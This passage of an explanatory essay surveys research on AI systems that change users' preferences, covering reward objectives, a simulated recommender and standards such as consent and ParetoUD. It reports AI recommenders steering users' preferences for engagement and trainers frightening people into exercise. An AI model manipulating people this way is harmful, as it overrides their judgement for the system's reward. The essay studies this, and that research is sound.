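subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | policy) = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

The table shows the policies that Carroll and colleagues find under each objective for four of their examples. When several policies are equally good, they list the one that seems least desirable.

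| Objective | Bob, before any conversion | Derek, not yet a poet | Trusting reader | Diana, while tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | Leave him alone | Urge him to write | Show clickbait | Leave her alone |
| Natural-shift reward | Leave him alone | Urge him to write | Show clickbait | Leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Show news | Leave her alone |

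Natural-shift reward fails Derek for the same reason initial reward does. If the assistant did nothing, he would keep his ambition, so natural-shift reward scores every step by that ambition.

The clickbait case shows how large the error can be. If the system showed only news, the reader would keep trusting it, and a trusting reader values clickbait at 3 a day. Showing clickbait for 30 days therefore has a natural-shift reward of 90, compared with 60 for news. The actual reader values the first day at 3 and every later day at 0, for a total of 3. The objective excludes the harm from changing her as well as any gain.

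A path-specific objective can make the same mistake if the designer treats the reader's trust as delicate. In their simulation, Farquhar and colleagues treated only users' tastes as delicate, and considered loyalty something a recommender may legitimately build through good service. They call deciding what is delicate a complicated ethical decision. Designers who hoped to avoid judging influence still have to decide which parts of a person the assistant may be rewarded for changing.

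The constraint avoids these errors because it forbids the assistant from influencing θ at all, even as a side effect. But in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, it leaves inaction as the only optimal policy. It requires the distribution over courses of θ to stay the same, so an assistant may not make a change of mind slightly more likely or bring it forward by a day. The assistant can still do useful things that don't affect θ, such as fetching whichever drink someone currently likes, if the drinks don't alter her tastes.

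### Penalising shifts in a simulated recommender

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalise changes in preferences instead of forbidding them. They start from courses of θ that they consider fairly safe, and measure how far a recommender takes people from them. If r(xₜ; θ) is how much someone with preferences θ values the item xₜ that she chose at step t, the distance is

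D = Σₜ E[r(xₜ; θₜ) − r(xₜ; θₜ safe)]

The distance is large if she now enjoys items that she would not have valued had her preferences followed the safe course. The paper uses two safe courses. In one she keeps her initial preferences, and in the other she develops the preferences she would have had with a recommender that picks items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. Subtracting a third of each distance from her engagement, Σₜ E[r(xₜ; θₜ)], leaves a third of

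penalised reward = Σₜ E[r(xₜ; θₜ) + r(xₜ; θ₀) + r(xₜ; θₜ natural)]

This is a compromise between real-time, initial and natural-shift reward. It protects Bob, since ten steps of conspiracy theories score 800 − 1,000 − 1,000 = −1,200, while inaction scores 100 on each reward, or 300 in total. But a large enough real-time reward can outweigh the penalties. If converted Bob valued each step of conspiracy theories at 300 instead of 100, converting him would be the best policy for any interaction of six steps or more.

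The researchers tested this on simulated users because nobody can observe real users' preferences directly. The users' preferences are directions on a circle, and most start near 130°. At each step a user drifts towards preferences that she expects the recommender to satisfy more easily, while giving some weight to her current ones. Users with preferences around 80° and 270° choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

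A developer would not know these rules, so the researchers trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 ten-step records containing only what the recommender offered and what each user chose. The network estimates a user's next preferences, and the researchers judged it by how well those estimates predicted the user's next choice. On new records, it did almost as well as exact inference using the actual rules. It could also predict how preferences would develop with the random recommender, which had not produced any of its training data.

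The researchers then compared recommenders that maximise engagement one step at a time with others that use reinforcement learning over a longer horizon. The table gives average totals for recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, using the true rules to measure preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
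| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement but drove users far from their initial preferences into one small region. What they chose there had negative value by their initial or natural preferences. The one-step recommender pushed users the same way, though less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users much closer to both safe courses. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which would matter to a company that depends on engagement.

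The penalised recommenders' high scores in the last column are expected, because they were trained to maximise the sum it reports. A more informative test is whether a developer who knows only the learned model of users could get the same result. When the researchers trained long-horizon recommenders entirely on that model, the penalised one achieved a true sum of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The model's estimates, 15.15 and 7.17, were in the right order, but the estimate for the unpenalised recommender, which steered people, was more than double the true value. A developer relying on the model would have picked the better recommender but underestimated how harmful the other one was.

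These results show that the method can work when users behave as the simulation assumes. The researchers designed the simulation so that a learning system would benefit from steering users and would learn to do it, and they acknowledge that real users' preferences probably change in more complicated ways. The method also needs a rule for how preferences lead to choices, although a moderately wrong rule did little damage in their tests.

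### The cost to helpful influence

These methods can also block influence that people would welcome. Under every objective in the earlier table, Diana's trainer never nudges her while she is tired. The methods can also keep an assistant from interfering when the natural course is itself bad. Suppose Bob's friends would turn him into a conspiracy theorist within a month if the assistant did nothing. Under the constraint, the assistant is not allowed to delay this by even a day. Under natural-shift reward, it would start supplying the conspiracy theories itself once the month was over.

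Carroll and colleagues accept in the 2022 paper that their penalty will count against some harmless recommenders. They defend it on the grounds that nobody has a complete list of good changes, and that a system that stays near changes people already trust should not do too much damage. Excessive caution is also easier for people to correct than harmful influence. If Diana's trainer is too cautious, she can complain, ask a friend to get her off the sofa or find another trainer. If an assistant wrongly converts Bob, however, he no longer sees anything to complain about, and the system may be doing the same to thousands of others.

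The case for caution is therefore strongest for systems that people use for purposes other than changing themselves, such as finding news or films. Their users lose little if the system isn't rewarded for changing their political views. The case is weaker for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose users want to change. Designers can exempt some changes. For example, they can treat knowledge of French as ordinary state and reward a tutor for increasing it. This doesn't help Diana, because the motivation she wants the trainer to strengthen is part of the θ that these methods protect.

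## Allowing influence that meets a stated standard

A rule against influence would forbid the service that Diana's trainer or a therapy chatbot offers. The alternative is to permit influence that meets a stated standard.

For skills, a standard is fairly easy to find. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, train a coach for people learning to race drones. The coach blends expert commands with the learner's own and adjusts from moment to moment how much it helps. Its objective is how well the learner would fly if the coach stopped helping now. The learner wants fast laps today and would accept more help, so the learner and the coach don't share a reward as they would in an assistance game. In a study with 33 people, 40 minutes of training with this coach cut lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and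 6.2% for two other coaching methods.

Drone racers agree that a faster lap is better, but there is no comparable measure of what Diana ought to want, and some people would rather an AI system didn't try to change what a person wants. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that takes a position and tries to influence its users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others objected to bias. Respondents also made exceptions, such as allowing aggressive language if a user had asked for it, so people who object to influence may still accept it when a user requests it.

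An example helps compare the possible standards. Suppose Diana would like to be fitter but always finds a reason to stay on the sofa. Her AI trainer can get her running three times a week in either of two ways. It can make her keen on running by telling her accurately what it would do for her sleep and her back, and answering her questions. Or it can make her afraid of not running by sending her true stories about people her age who had heart attacks, and asking whether she has noticed any palpitations.

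### A change that every self prefers

Carroll and colleagues' standard looks at outcomes and asks every possible self to approve. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when θ scores every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

Influence is therefore ruled out if it fails the standard under even one θ that the person could come to have. The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is individually rational if no party would do better by staying out of it.

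Inaction always passes this test, so Carroll and colleagues also require the system to choose a policy that is Pareto efficient among the unambiguously desirable ones. This means that no other policy in the group is at least as good by every θ and better by at least one. They call the combined objective ParetoUD.

Their example of influence that passes is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to pursue either career or do nothing, in which case Taylor stays stuck. The cook and the teacher would each prefer their own career, and stuck Taylor would be equally happy with both. All three consider staying stuck the worst outcome. Some invented numbers fit this description:

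| θ that scores the outcome | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Cook | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Teacher | 0 | 3 | 8 |

No policy is best for all three selves, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But either career is better than staying stuck by each self's standard, so ParetoUD requires the system to act. This result doesn't depend on comparing one self's ratings with another's, so the same policies would pass if the teacher's ratings were all a hundred times larger.

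ParetoUD doesn't specify which career to encourage. Carroll and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily, and suggest that later work could use voting methods to share the gains fairly among the selves. In Taylor's case, a coin toss would give the cook and the teacher an expected 5.5 each, which is fair to both, although only one of them will ever exist. Arbitrary tie-breaking could also serve other interests. For example, a company that earned commission from cookery schools could send everyone like Taylor to one and still satisfy the objective.

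### When the selves disagree

In the original version of Diana's story, she rates each step of being left alone at 10 while she is tired, and each nudge at −100. A single nudge lowers her total by 110, so inaction is the only policy that passes, as it is for Bob and Derek. Carroll and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of ParetoUD. They add that if no action is unambiguously good, designers might reconsider whether to build the system. That conclusion would be odd for a personal trainer, since people hire trainers to overcome their reluctance.

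Now take the milder Diana, who would like to be fitter, and suppose she and her possible later selves score the two methods like this:

| θ that scores the whole course of events | Left alone | Honest reasons | Frightening stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Keen | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Frightened | −9 | −4 | −3 |

Both methods pass because each of Diana's selves prefers either one to being left alone. Neither is better by every standard, because frightened Diana is glad to have the warnings. Under ParetoUD, the trainer may therefore use either method.

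Diana's fear doesn't affect this result. Frightened Diana is unhappy in all three columns, so her unhappiness cancels out in the comparison. The model doesn't compare being frightened with not being frightened under any θ. The same thing happens in Carroll and colleagues' example of a man who drinks one unit of water less than he aims for. Making him anxious leads him to drink more, and he prefers that to drinking less even when anxious. Their table of results lists raising his anxiety as the ParetoUD policy, although they mark it as hard to assess. The objective therefore lets an assistant frighten this man about dehydration, even though it stops a trainer from nudging tired Diana off the sofa.

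The result for Diana would also change if she were slightly more reluctant. If she scored the honest reasons at −1 instead of 2, they would fail the standard, however much she enjoyed running afterwards.

A self that will almost certainly never exist can have the same effect. Carroll and colleagues count a θ as reachable if at least one policy has some chance of producing it. Suppose that a strange enough selection of articles could convince Diana that running uses up a fixed supply of heartbeats, and that this Diana would score both methods at −50. The trainer doesn't intend to show her those articles, but because it could, this θ belongs to Θ and rules out the honest reasons. The standard therefore allows less help from a more persuasive trainer, because such a trainer can reach more selves and any of them might rule out its help.

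One repair is to count only the selves that would occur under the policy or under inaction. The self that believes in the heartbeats would then lose her veto, while original Bob would keep his because he exists at the start. But almost any conversation has some tiny chance of producing a strange self, so designers would also need to set a minimum probability for a self to count. The repair makes no difference to the frightening stories, because reluctant Diana and frightened Diana both prefer them to inaction.

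### Asking the person how she wants to change

Diana might simply object to being frightened. Such a wish is about her own preferences, and outcome scores can leave it out. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. The second wish is a second-order desire, and on Frankfurt's view it is why the addiction acts against the man's own will. The economist David George used the same idea in *Preference Pollution* (2001) to argue that markets can leave people with desires they would rather not have.

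Carroll and colleagues cite George, as well as Franklin and colleagues, for such meta-preferences. If reward functions could evaluate changes in θ, as Alice's contract also required, Diana could assign a positive value to becoming keen through honest reasons and a large negative value to becoming frightened. This standard distinguishes between the two methods, while ParetoUD does not.

Developers can also ask users directly. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, and have its recommender take the answer into account. Meta could later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. The researchers point out that a platform's interests may conflict with the answers, and that it may be wrong to respect some of them.

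*Constructive Alignment* treats a limit on influence as another wish that people may have about their own preferences. An assistant gets a total budget B for moving someone's preferences away from the course they would take under a baseline policy, and a maximum δ_max for each step. If dₜ is the distance between the two courses at step t, the limits are

Σₜ dₜ ≤ B, with no single-step shift larger than δ_max

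In education, the baseline could be the influence of a human tutor. Suppose that, under the baseline, Diana would choose to run on 10% of free evenings, and that the trainer raises this by 4 percentage points a week for ten weeks. The weekly distances from the baseline are 4, 8 and so on up to 40, for a total of 220. If the trainer raised the figure to 50% in the first week and kept it there, the total would be 400. A total budget of 250 and a maximum weekly change of 5 points therefore allow the gradual change and rule out the sudden one. These limits don't restrict the trainer's methods, so a trainer that frightened her a little more each week would stay within them.

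### Consent before and after

An older standard comes from work on nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote in *Nudge* (2008) that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In Paul and Sunstein's version, only the later self judges. The stories could meet that standard, because frightened Diana may well say that the stories saved her life.

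The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2022 that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it. He applies this test to her overall judgement, which gives some weight to what she values at other times, so a passing mood need not determine whether the nudge is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of his test to whole policies and to every θ.

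Asking Diana beforehand helps only if the question covers the method. She might agree to "encouragement" and then be appalled by the messages she gets. If the trainer tells her that it plans to send stories about heart attacks, she can refuse, or she can agree, as some people do when they ask a friend to frighten them out of smoking. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that influence a person is aware of is persuasion if the person meaningfully assents to it and coercion if they don't. By this reasoning, the heart attack stories could count as persuasion if Diana agreed to them.

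But the trainer can influence her consent. It might send an alarming story before asking how she would like to be motivated, and by then she may want more of them. George's answer was that most changes affect first-order preferences, and that second-order preferences can still serve as a standard as long as the two don't change together. This may be true of snack advertising, which leaves many people wishing they ate less. It is risky to assume it of an assistant that talks to someone every day, because fear can change both kinds of preference. Fear makes Diana want to run and also want to stay frightened, since she thinks the fear is keeping her alive.

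Some precautions would make her consent better evidence. Someone with no stake in the answer could describe the methods and ask for her consent before the trainer starts, then ask again during a break from the trainer. Her consent could also expire unless she renewed it. These precautions don't help someone who arrives already frightened. They also don't settle what the trainer should do when her earlier and later answers conflict, which is the problem that precommitment raises.

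### Agreeing to become someone else

Consent beforehand is also weak evidence if the person can't know what she is agreeing to. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences, such as having a first child, that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about most. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't accurately imagine what it will be like, and her values may be different afterward. If Paul is right, people who approve or refuse such an experience in advance do so without knowing how good the outcome would be.

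Diana can mostly tell in advance what running three times a week would be like, because she has been out of breath before, can talk to people who run, and can try it for two weeks. Derek's case is harder, because life as a poet changes his ambition and he may have no way to try it first. The more a change resembles having a child, the less an assistant can rely on a single agreement at the start.

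Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who only partly know what they are seeking. A student takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love music that still bores her. She can't yet give the reasons a music lover would give, so she relies on temporary ones, such as a good grade. Callard argues that the student is still acting rationally and that she helps make herself into a person with the new value.

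If so, a standard that demands full endorsement beforehand is too strict, because it would rule out help that an aspirant is asking for. Diana doesn't enjoy running, but she may want to become someone who does. The trainer could suggest that she run with a friend, whose company is reason enough to go until she starts to like running. It could also ask her every few weeks whether she still wants this, so that her answers can reflect her growing experience. Fear can also get her out of the house, but she would then be running to relieve the fear, and she might learn nothing about why other people like running.

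### How the change comes about

Two people can go through the same change of θ, one by thinking it over and the other because someone manipulated her. Nora Ammann, in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), therefore distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate value change. She argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor prevent legitimate changes. The second requirement rules out reward lock-in, which a standard that only prohibits manipulation might allow. She has proposed judging legitimacy by how much people themselves determine the change. Diana helps determine how her values change when she questions the trainer's reasons and decides which of them matter to her, but she does so much less if the trainer has chosen every story for its effect on her pulse.

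The distinction also affects how a system should learn. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgements shift over time, developers need to know why a preference changed before deciding how to use the new data. If someone's later answers reflect better-formed preferences, a developer could give them more weight. If the answers merely fluctuate, methods that tolerate noisy feedback are more suitable. By the same reasoning, the trainer should learn from keen Diana's ratings and discount frightened Diana's. To do this, it would need a record of how it had influenced her and a judgement about which of its methods were legitimate.

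Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues don't offer a single definition for AI systems. They describe four features that a definition might use:

- Incentive: influencing the person increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: the system behaves as though it is planning how its influence will serve its objective.
- Covertness: the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her.
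- Harm: the influence leaves her worse off.

A trainer rewarded for each run has an incentive to use either of the two methods, so the incentive doesn't distinguish them. A tutoring system that chooses maths exercises has an incentive to change its pupils' beliefs, and would be useless without one. A system may also have an incentive to manipulate someone but never learn to act on it, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by chance, so an incentive is neither proof of manipulation nor necessary for it.

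Intent is harder to establish. One definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss counts an action as intended if the system had alternatives and none was better according to its own model of the world. Checking this requires access to that model, which may exist only implicitly inside a neural network. Another approach is to see how the system adapts. If the stories stopped frightening Diana and the trainer switched to more alarming ones, that would suggest it had been using her fear. But a trainer that found a clearer explanation when its first one failed would also be adapting, so influence can be intended without being bad.

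Covertness distinguishes the methods better. The honest reasons still work if Diana knows why the trainer is giving them, while the stories may not work if each is labeled as chosen to alarm her. But what users understand is hard to measure. People can be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it changed them makes them more likely to say yes. It is also unclear how much they need to know. Diana may know that she is talking to an AI system without knowing that its developers reward it for every run.

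The trainer's stories could be manipulative even if every one is true. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists, among tactics that might count as manipulation, inducing an emotional state that makes an action seem more appropriate than it is. On that account, the test is whether the fear is out of proportion to the danger. Graphic warnings about smoking frighten people without obviously manipulating them, because smoking is very dangerous. Some of the trainer's stories might be fair if Diana's doctor had told her that inactivity was putting her heart at serious risk, but if she is healthy and thirty, they mislead her about her own body.

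To judge whether influence harms someone, we have to compare the result with what would otherwise have happened. Diana gains fitness and loses peace of mind, and someone has to decide whether that leaves her better off. Carroll, Chan and colleagues expect such decisions to be politically contentious outside simple cases. They also note that influence can be wrong even when it benefits someone, if it bypasses that person's reasoning.

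*SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) groups reasons why influence may be unethical under secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity (influence that comes from outside the person). The groups overlap, and the framework is a checklist with no rule for weighing one concern against another. In Diana's case, it reveals a problem that the four features of manipulation miss. If the trainer chose the stories after reading her searches about chest pain, it invaded her privacy. Using those searches to choose its honest reasons would also have invaded her privacy, so even the better method can be objectionable.

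### What a system could check for itself

A standard is easier to build into an assistant if the assistant can calculate whether a planned action meets it. Every standard discussed here leaves part of the work to people:

| Standard | What a system could calculate | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Every self prefers the policy to inaction | The total for each θ, given a model of the person | Which selves count, and what inaction means |
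| The influence stays within a budget | The distance from the baseline | The baseline and the size of the budget |
| The person consents | Whether an action matches her recorded wishes | Whether she was informed and free to refuse |
| She determines the change herself | Little beyond signs such as the questions she asks | How much control is enough |
| No incentive to influence her | Whether a causal diagram contains one | Whether the diagram is right, and which incentives are acceptable |
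| No intent to influence her | Whether the system adapts to keep its influence | How much planning counts as intent |
| No covertness | How well users can predict what the system does | What users need to know |
| No harm | An estimate of her life without the influence | Which changes are for the worse |

Unambiguous desirability is the closest to something a computer could check, but the computer would first need a model of the person. Carroll and colleagues sketch how a developer might build one by learning reward functions from many people in different states, assuming that people in the same state share the same reward function. Keen Diana's ratings would then come from people who already love running, and would leave out many who tried it, hated it and stopped. Even with a perfect model, a developer would have trouble finding the best policy, and Carroll and colleagues list ParetoUD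 as one of their two hardest objectives to optimise.

Diana's own wishes, her control over the change and the openness of the method are the standards that best separate honest reasons from frightening stories, but they are also among the hardest to calculate. If an assistant judged its own methods by them, the judgment wouldn't be independent. If its developers trained it to pass such a test, it might learn to get consent from people who hadn't understood the question.

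Other people can make some of these judgements in advance. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues look to journalism, advertising and research on human subjects for ways to govern systems that influence people. The rules for research suit a personal trainer quite well. An ethics committee reviews the methods before anyone takes part, and participants are told about the procedure, agree to it and can leave at any time. Such a committee could reject the frightening stories before Diana read any of them, so the decision would not depend on her judgement after the stories had frightened her.

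## Where the views part: whose evaluation counts, and against what baseline

An ethics committee that approved a personal trainer's nudges but rejected a feed of conspiracy theories would have to justify the distinction by something other than the ratings, because in Carroll and colleagues' original examples, Diana's two selves give exactly the same ratings as Bob's.

### The same mathematics for Bob and Diana

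The transitions also match, so any rule that uses only rewards and transitions has to treat Bob and Diana alike. Carroll and colleagues therefore argue that the right answer in each case may not be identifiable from the mathematics.

The argument depends on two verdicts, that converting Bob is wrong and that nudging Diana is right. Carroll and colleagues assume both for the sake of argument, and admit that nudging Diana when she is tired and doesn't want it may be paternalistic. The example proves nothing to someone who would leave both of them alone. But other pairs would work equally well. For example, a man who dreads physiotherapy but is glad of every session once it is under way could give the same ratings as Bob.

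One objection is that the model leaves out relevant facts. Conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is mostly healthy, and ratings that ignore this are flawed. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete model. But they answer that developers could not in practice include everything relevant in the ratings, and could easily end up learning the same ratings for two such cases.

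To test the reply, suppose each model also includes the missing ratings, namely how each self rates the change from one self to the other. If tired Diana would be glad to be talked off the sofa and original Bob hates the thought of being converted, the two models differ and the reply succeeds. But tired Diana may object to being changed as strongly as original Bob does, and energised Diana may approve of the change as strongly as converted Bob does, in which case the expanded models would match again.

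A designer could instead add a fact, such as whether the content is true. This separates the cases only if the designer also decides that falsehood counts against a change. Converted Bob might agree with that principle, since he thinks the theories are true. So part of what the model leaves out is a judgement about which differences matter.

With only two cases, the designer could write a rule about conspiracy theories. But a social media recommender affects its users' hobbies, travel plans and party loyalties, and nobody can write a separate rule for every change it might cause.

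### Eight objectives on five examples

Carroll and colleagues work out what an optimal system would do under each of their eight objectives in five examples. The table shows how desirable they consider each resulting behaviour: ✓ means desirable, (✓) roughly desirable, ? hard to assess and ✗ undesirable. They stress that these are their own normative judgements and that others may disagree. Bob starts with his original outlook, Diana starts tired, Derek ambitious and the reader trusting. The last column covers the man who always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for.

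| Objective | Bob | Diana | Derek | Reader | Water drinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert ✗ | Nudge ? | Leave alone ✓ | News, then clickbait on the last step ✓ | Leave alone (✓) |
| Final | Convert ✗ | Nudge ? | Urge to write until the last step ✗ | News ✓ | Leave alone (✓) |
| Initial | Leave alone ✓ | Leave alone (✓) | Urge to write ✗ | Clickbait ✗ | Worry him ? |
| Natural-shift | Leave alone ✓ | Leave alone (✓) | Urge to write ✗ | Clickbait ✗ | Worry him ? |
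| Constrained real-time | Leave alone ✓ | Leave alone (✓) | Leave alone ✓ | News ✓ | Leave alone (✓) |
| Myopic | Leave alone ✓ | Leave alone (✓) | Urge to write ✗ | Clickbait ✗ | Worry him more ✗ |
| Privileged | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Worry him ? |
| ParetoUD | Leave alone ✓ | Leave alone (✓) | Leave alone ✓ | News ✓ | Worry him ? |

The columns for Bob and Diana show the identifiability problem. Seven of the objectives each either influence both of them or leave both alone. The exception is privileged reward, where the designer picks θ. If the committee decided that nudging Diana was right, each of the other seven would fail in one of these columns.

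Constrained real-time reward is the only objective in the table without a ✗ or a question mark. It avoids them by leaving people alone or by showing the reader news, which counts as inaction in her example. The choice of examples also favors it. The table omits Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. This objective would leave Taylor stuck, which every version of Taylor considers the worst outcome. Carroll and colleagues use the examples to show that each objective can go wrong or be too cautious, so the number of marks is weak evidence of which objective would do best in practice.

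### One behaviour, three explanations

The table assumes that the system knows each person's rewards. A system that has to infer them from behaviour may be unable to tell whether they have changed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

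In an appendix, they add an AI system that can leave the person alone or override her, so that she behaves exactly as someone with a different reward function would. Manipulative advertising is a mild form of this, and coercive brain surgery an extreme one. Suppose that a system has intervened on Bob, who used to avoid conspiracy theories and now seeks them out. Three explanations fit everything he does:

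- Bob plans rationally throughout, and his reward function favours conspiracy theories after an intervention.
- The system has overridden Bob's planning, but by coincidence it makes him do what his reward function favours after an intervention.
- The system has overridden Bob's planning, and his reward function still favours avoiding conspiracy theories.

The evidence rules out only the combination of rational planning and an unchanged reward function, because it predicts that Bob would still avoid the theories. Watching him for longer can't distinguish the other three, since they predict the same behavior in every situation.

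Armstrong and Mindermann propose defining overriding in terms of regret, the gap between what a person could have achieved according to her reward function and what her behaviour achieves. A system overrides her reward function if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret. Bob's regret is zero under the first explanation and large under the third, so someone has to choose an explanation before using the definition to judge whether a system has overridden his reward function.

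It also has "no natural zero or default". A system that could make someone perfectly rational, but doesn't, counts as overriding her too. If Diana's reward function favours exercise, a trainer that could get her off the sofa but leaves her there has overridden her.

A system may override someone even when it is nearly sure of the right explanation. Suppose it is 99% confident that overriding a woman would leave her reward function unchanged. If it leaves her alone, she gets a total reward of 10. If it makes her pursue something very easy to obtain, she gets 9 by her unchanged reward function, but 200 by the unlikely one that approves of her new behaviour. The expected total is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91, which is more than 10, so the system overrides her. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Pascal's wager, in which a huge reward makes up for a tiny probability.

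They suggest that evidence about how a person reaches a decision could help identify the person's goal when behaviour doesn't. In their example, a poker player calls a bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If we could see that her reasoning used only the cards, the first explanation would be much more natural.

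For Bob, the equivalent would be evidence of how he came to believe the theories, such as whether he compared sources or only responded to repetition. To use that evidence, developers would still need a rule about which processes count as reasoning and which as overriding. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, and infer that people share assumptions they could not have learned from observation alone. But they also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

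Studying the rewards further cannot distinguish Bob from Diana, so progress depends on the rule for deciding which changes are legitimate. If people from many backgrounds saw how such changes came about and agreed on which were legitimate, developers would have a defensible assumption to build in. If they disagreed, developers would have to choose whose assumption to use.

### Adding up a life

A committee that couldn't agree on a rule might weigh the selves against each other by adding up what each would gain or lose. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a reason for caution. Parfit contrasts two theories of what it is rational to do. On the self-interest theory, a person should do what will be best for her over her whole life. On the present-aim theory, she should do what best achieves her current aims. The self-interest theory gives equal weight to every time in her life but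 no weight to other people as such. Parfit asks why reasons should depend on who someone is but not on when she is acting.

Carroll and colleagues consider the present-aim theory broadly equivalent to initial reward, perhaps with replanning as the person's aims change. They find no clear match for the self-interest theory, because "best in the long run" doesn't specify whose preferences decide what is best. If Bob's two selves disagree as deeply as two strangers would, we need an argument to show that one self's gain makes up for the other's loss.

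Adding up rewards over time is doubtful even when preferences stay the same. A life that someone rates at 1 in the first decade, 2 in the second and so on up to 10 has the same total as a life that runs from 10 down to 1. The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1991 that the improving life can still be the better one. If he is right, no sum of separate steps can fully measure how well a life goes, so none of the eight objectives can.

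### Judging a life by the person who leads it

Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who would prefer being single if she married, and would prefer being married if she stayed single. Some invented ratings fit this description:

| Self | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 6 | 8 |
| Single | 7 | 4 |

If she follows the preferences she will have after choosing, she will think she chose wrongly either way. Bykvist argues that only her feelings about a life while she is leading it count. That leaves the 6 her married self gives marriage and the 4 her single self gives single life, so she should marry, although she will then envy her single friends.

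The view has the awkward consequence that the system seems to have a reason to convert Bob, since converted Bob is delighted with his life while original Bob is merely content with his. Carroll and colleagues object that Bykvist's approach trusts the future self's judgement, which is questionable when someone may have manipulated that self into approving.

The view also requires comparing a score of 6 from one self with a score of 4 from another. In another paper, *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist argues that we risk incoherence if we let preferences determine what is better for someone and desires determine what is good for her. Suppose a woman is glad to be married but would rather be single, and would hate being single if she were. Her marriage is then good for her, and single life would be bad for her. But according to the preferences she has while married, single life would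 still be better for her than marriage.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) followed a long period in which he was deciding whether to adopt a child. Pettigrew proposes that someone facing such a choice should think of herself as a collective of selves with different values. If self i gives an outcome o the utility uᵢ(o) and has the weight wᵢ, the collective's utility is

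U(o) = Σᵢ wᵢ × uᵢ(o), with weights that add up to 1

Suppose a woman currently rates adopting a child at 4 and staying childless at 6. If she adopted, her future self would rate the adoption at 9, and if she didn't, her future self would still rate being childless at 6. When her present and future selves have equal weights, adoption scores 6.5 and staying childless scores 6. If the present self has a weight of 0.7, adoption scores 5.5. She should adopt if the weight of her present self is below 0.6.

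Initial reward gives all the weight to the person's first self, and final reward gives it all to the last. Real-time reward lets each self score only the steps at which it exists, so a system can increase a self's share of the total by keeping the person in that state for longer. Fixed weights prevent this. If original Bob and the self he ends up as each score the whole interaction with equal weight, converting him for ten steps scores 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1,000 = 0, and leaving him alone scores 100, so the system leaves him alone however long the interaction lasts. It would convert him only if original Bob's weight were below 0.45.

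The main objection is that the result depends on the weights, and the theory leaves people to find them. Carroll and colleagues add two difficulties. If someone reassesses the weights at every decision, her plans may become inconsistent. The woman might start adoption proceedings while giving her present self a weight of 0.5, then raise it to 0.7 a year later and withdraw, even though her ratings haven't changed. An assistant could avoid this by committing to one set of weights, but someone would still have to choose them.

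The other difficulty is that a person's utilities may already include their view of their later selves. When original Bob rates conspiracy theories at −100, he may have considered that he would come to enjoy them and decided that such enjoyment is worth nothing. Giving converted Bob a weight of 0.5 would then overrule that judgement.

A designer could give less weight to selves produced by outside pressure. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that changes in values can come from outside or from within, and that philosophers have hardly considered what such changes mean for autonomy. But the designer would then need a rule about which changes are legitimate, which the designer could not get from the ratings.

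### Which selves vote, and on what scale

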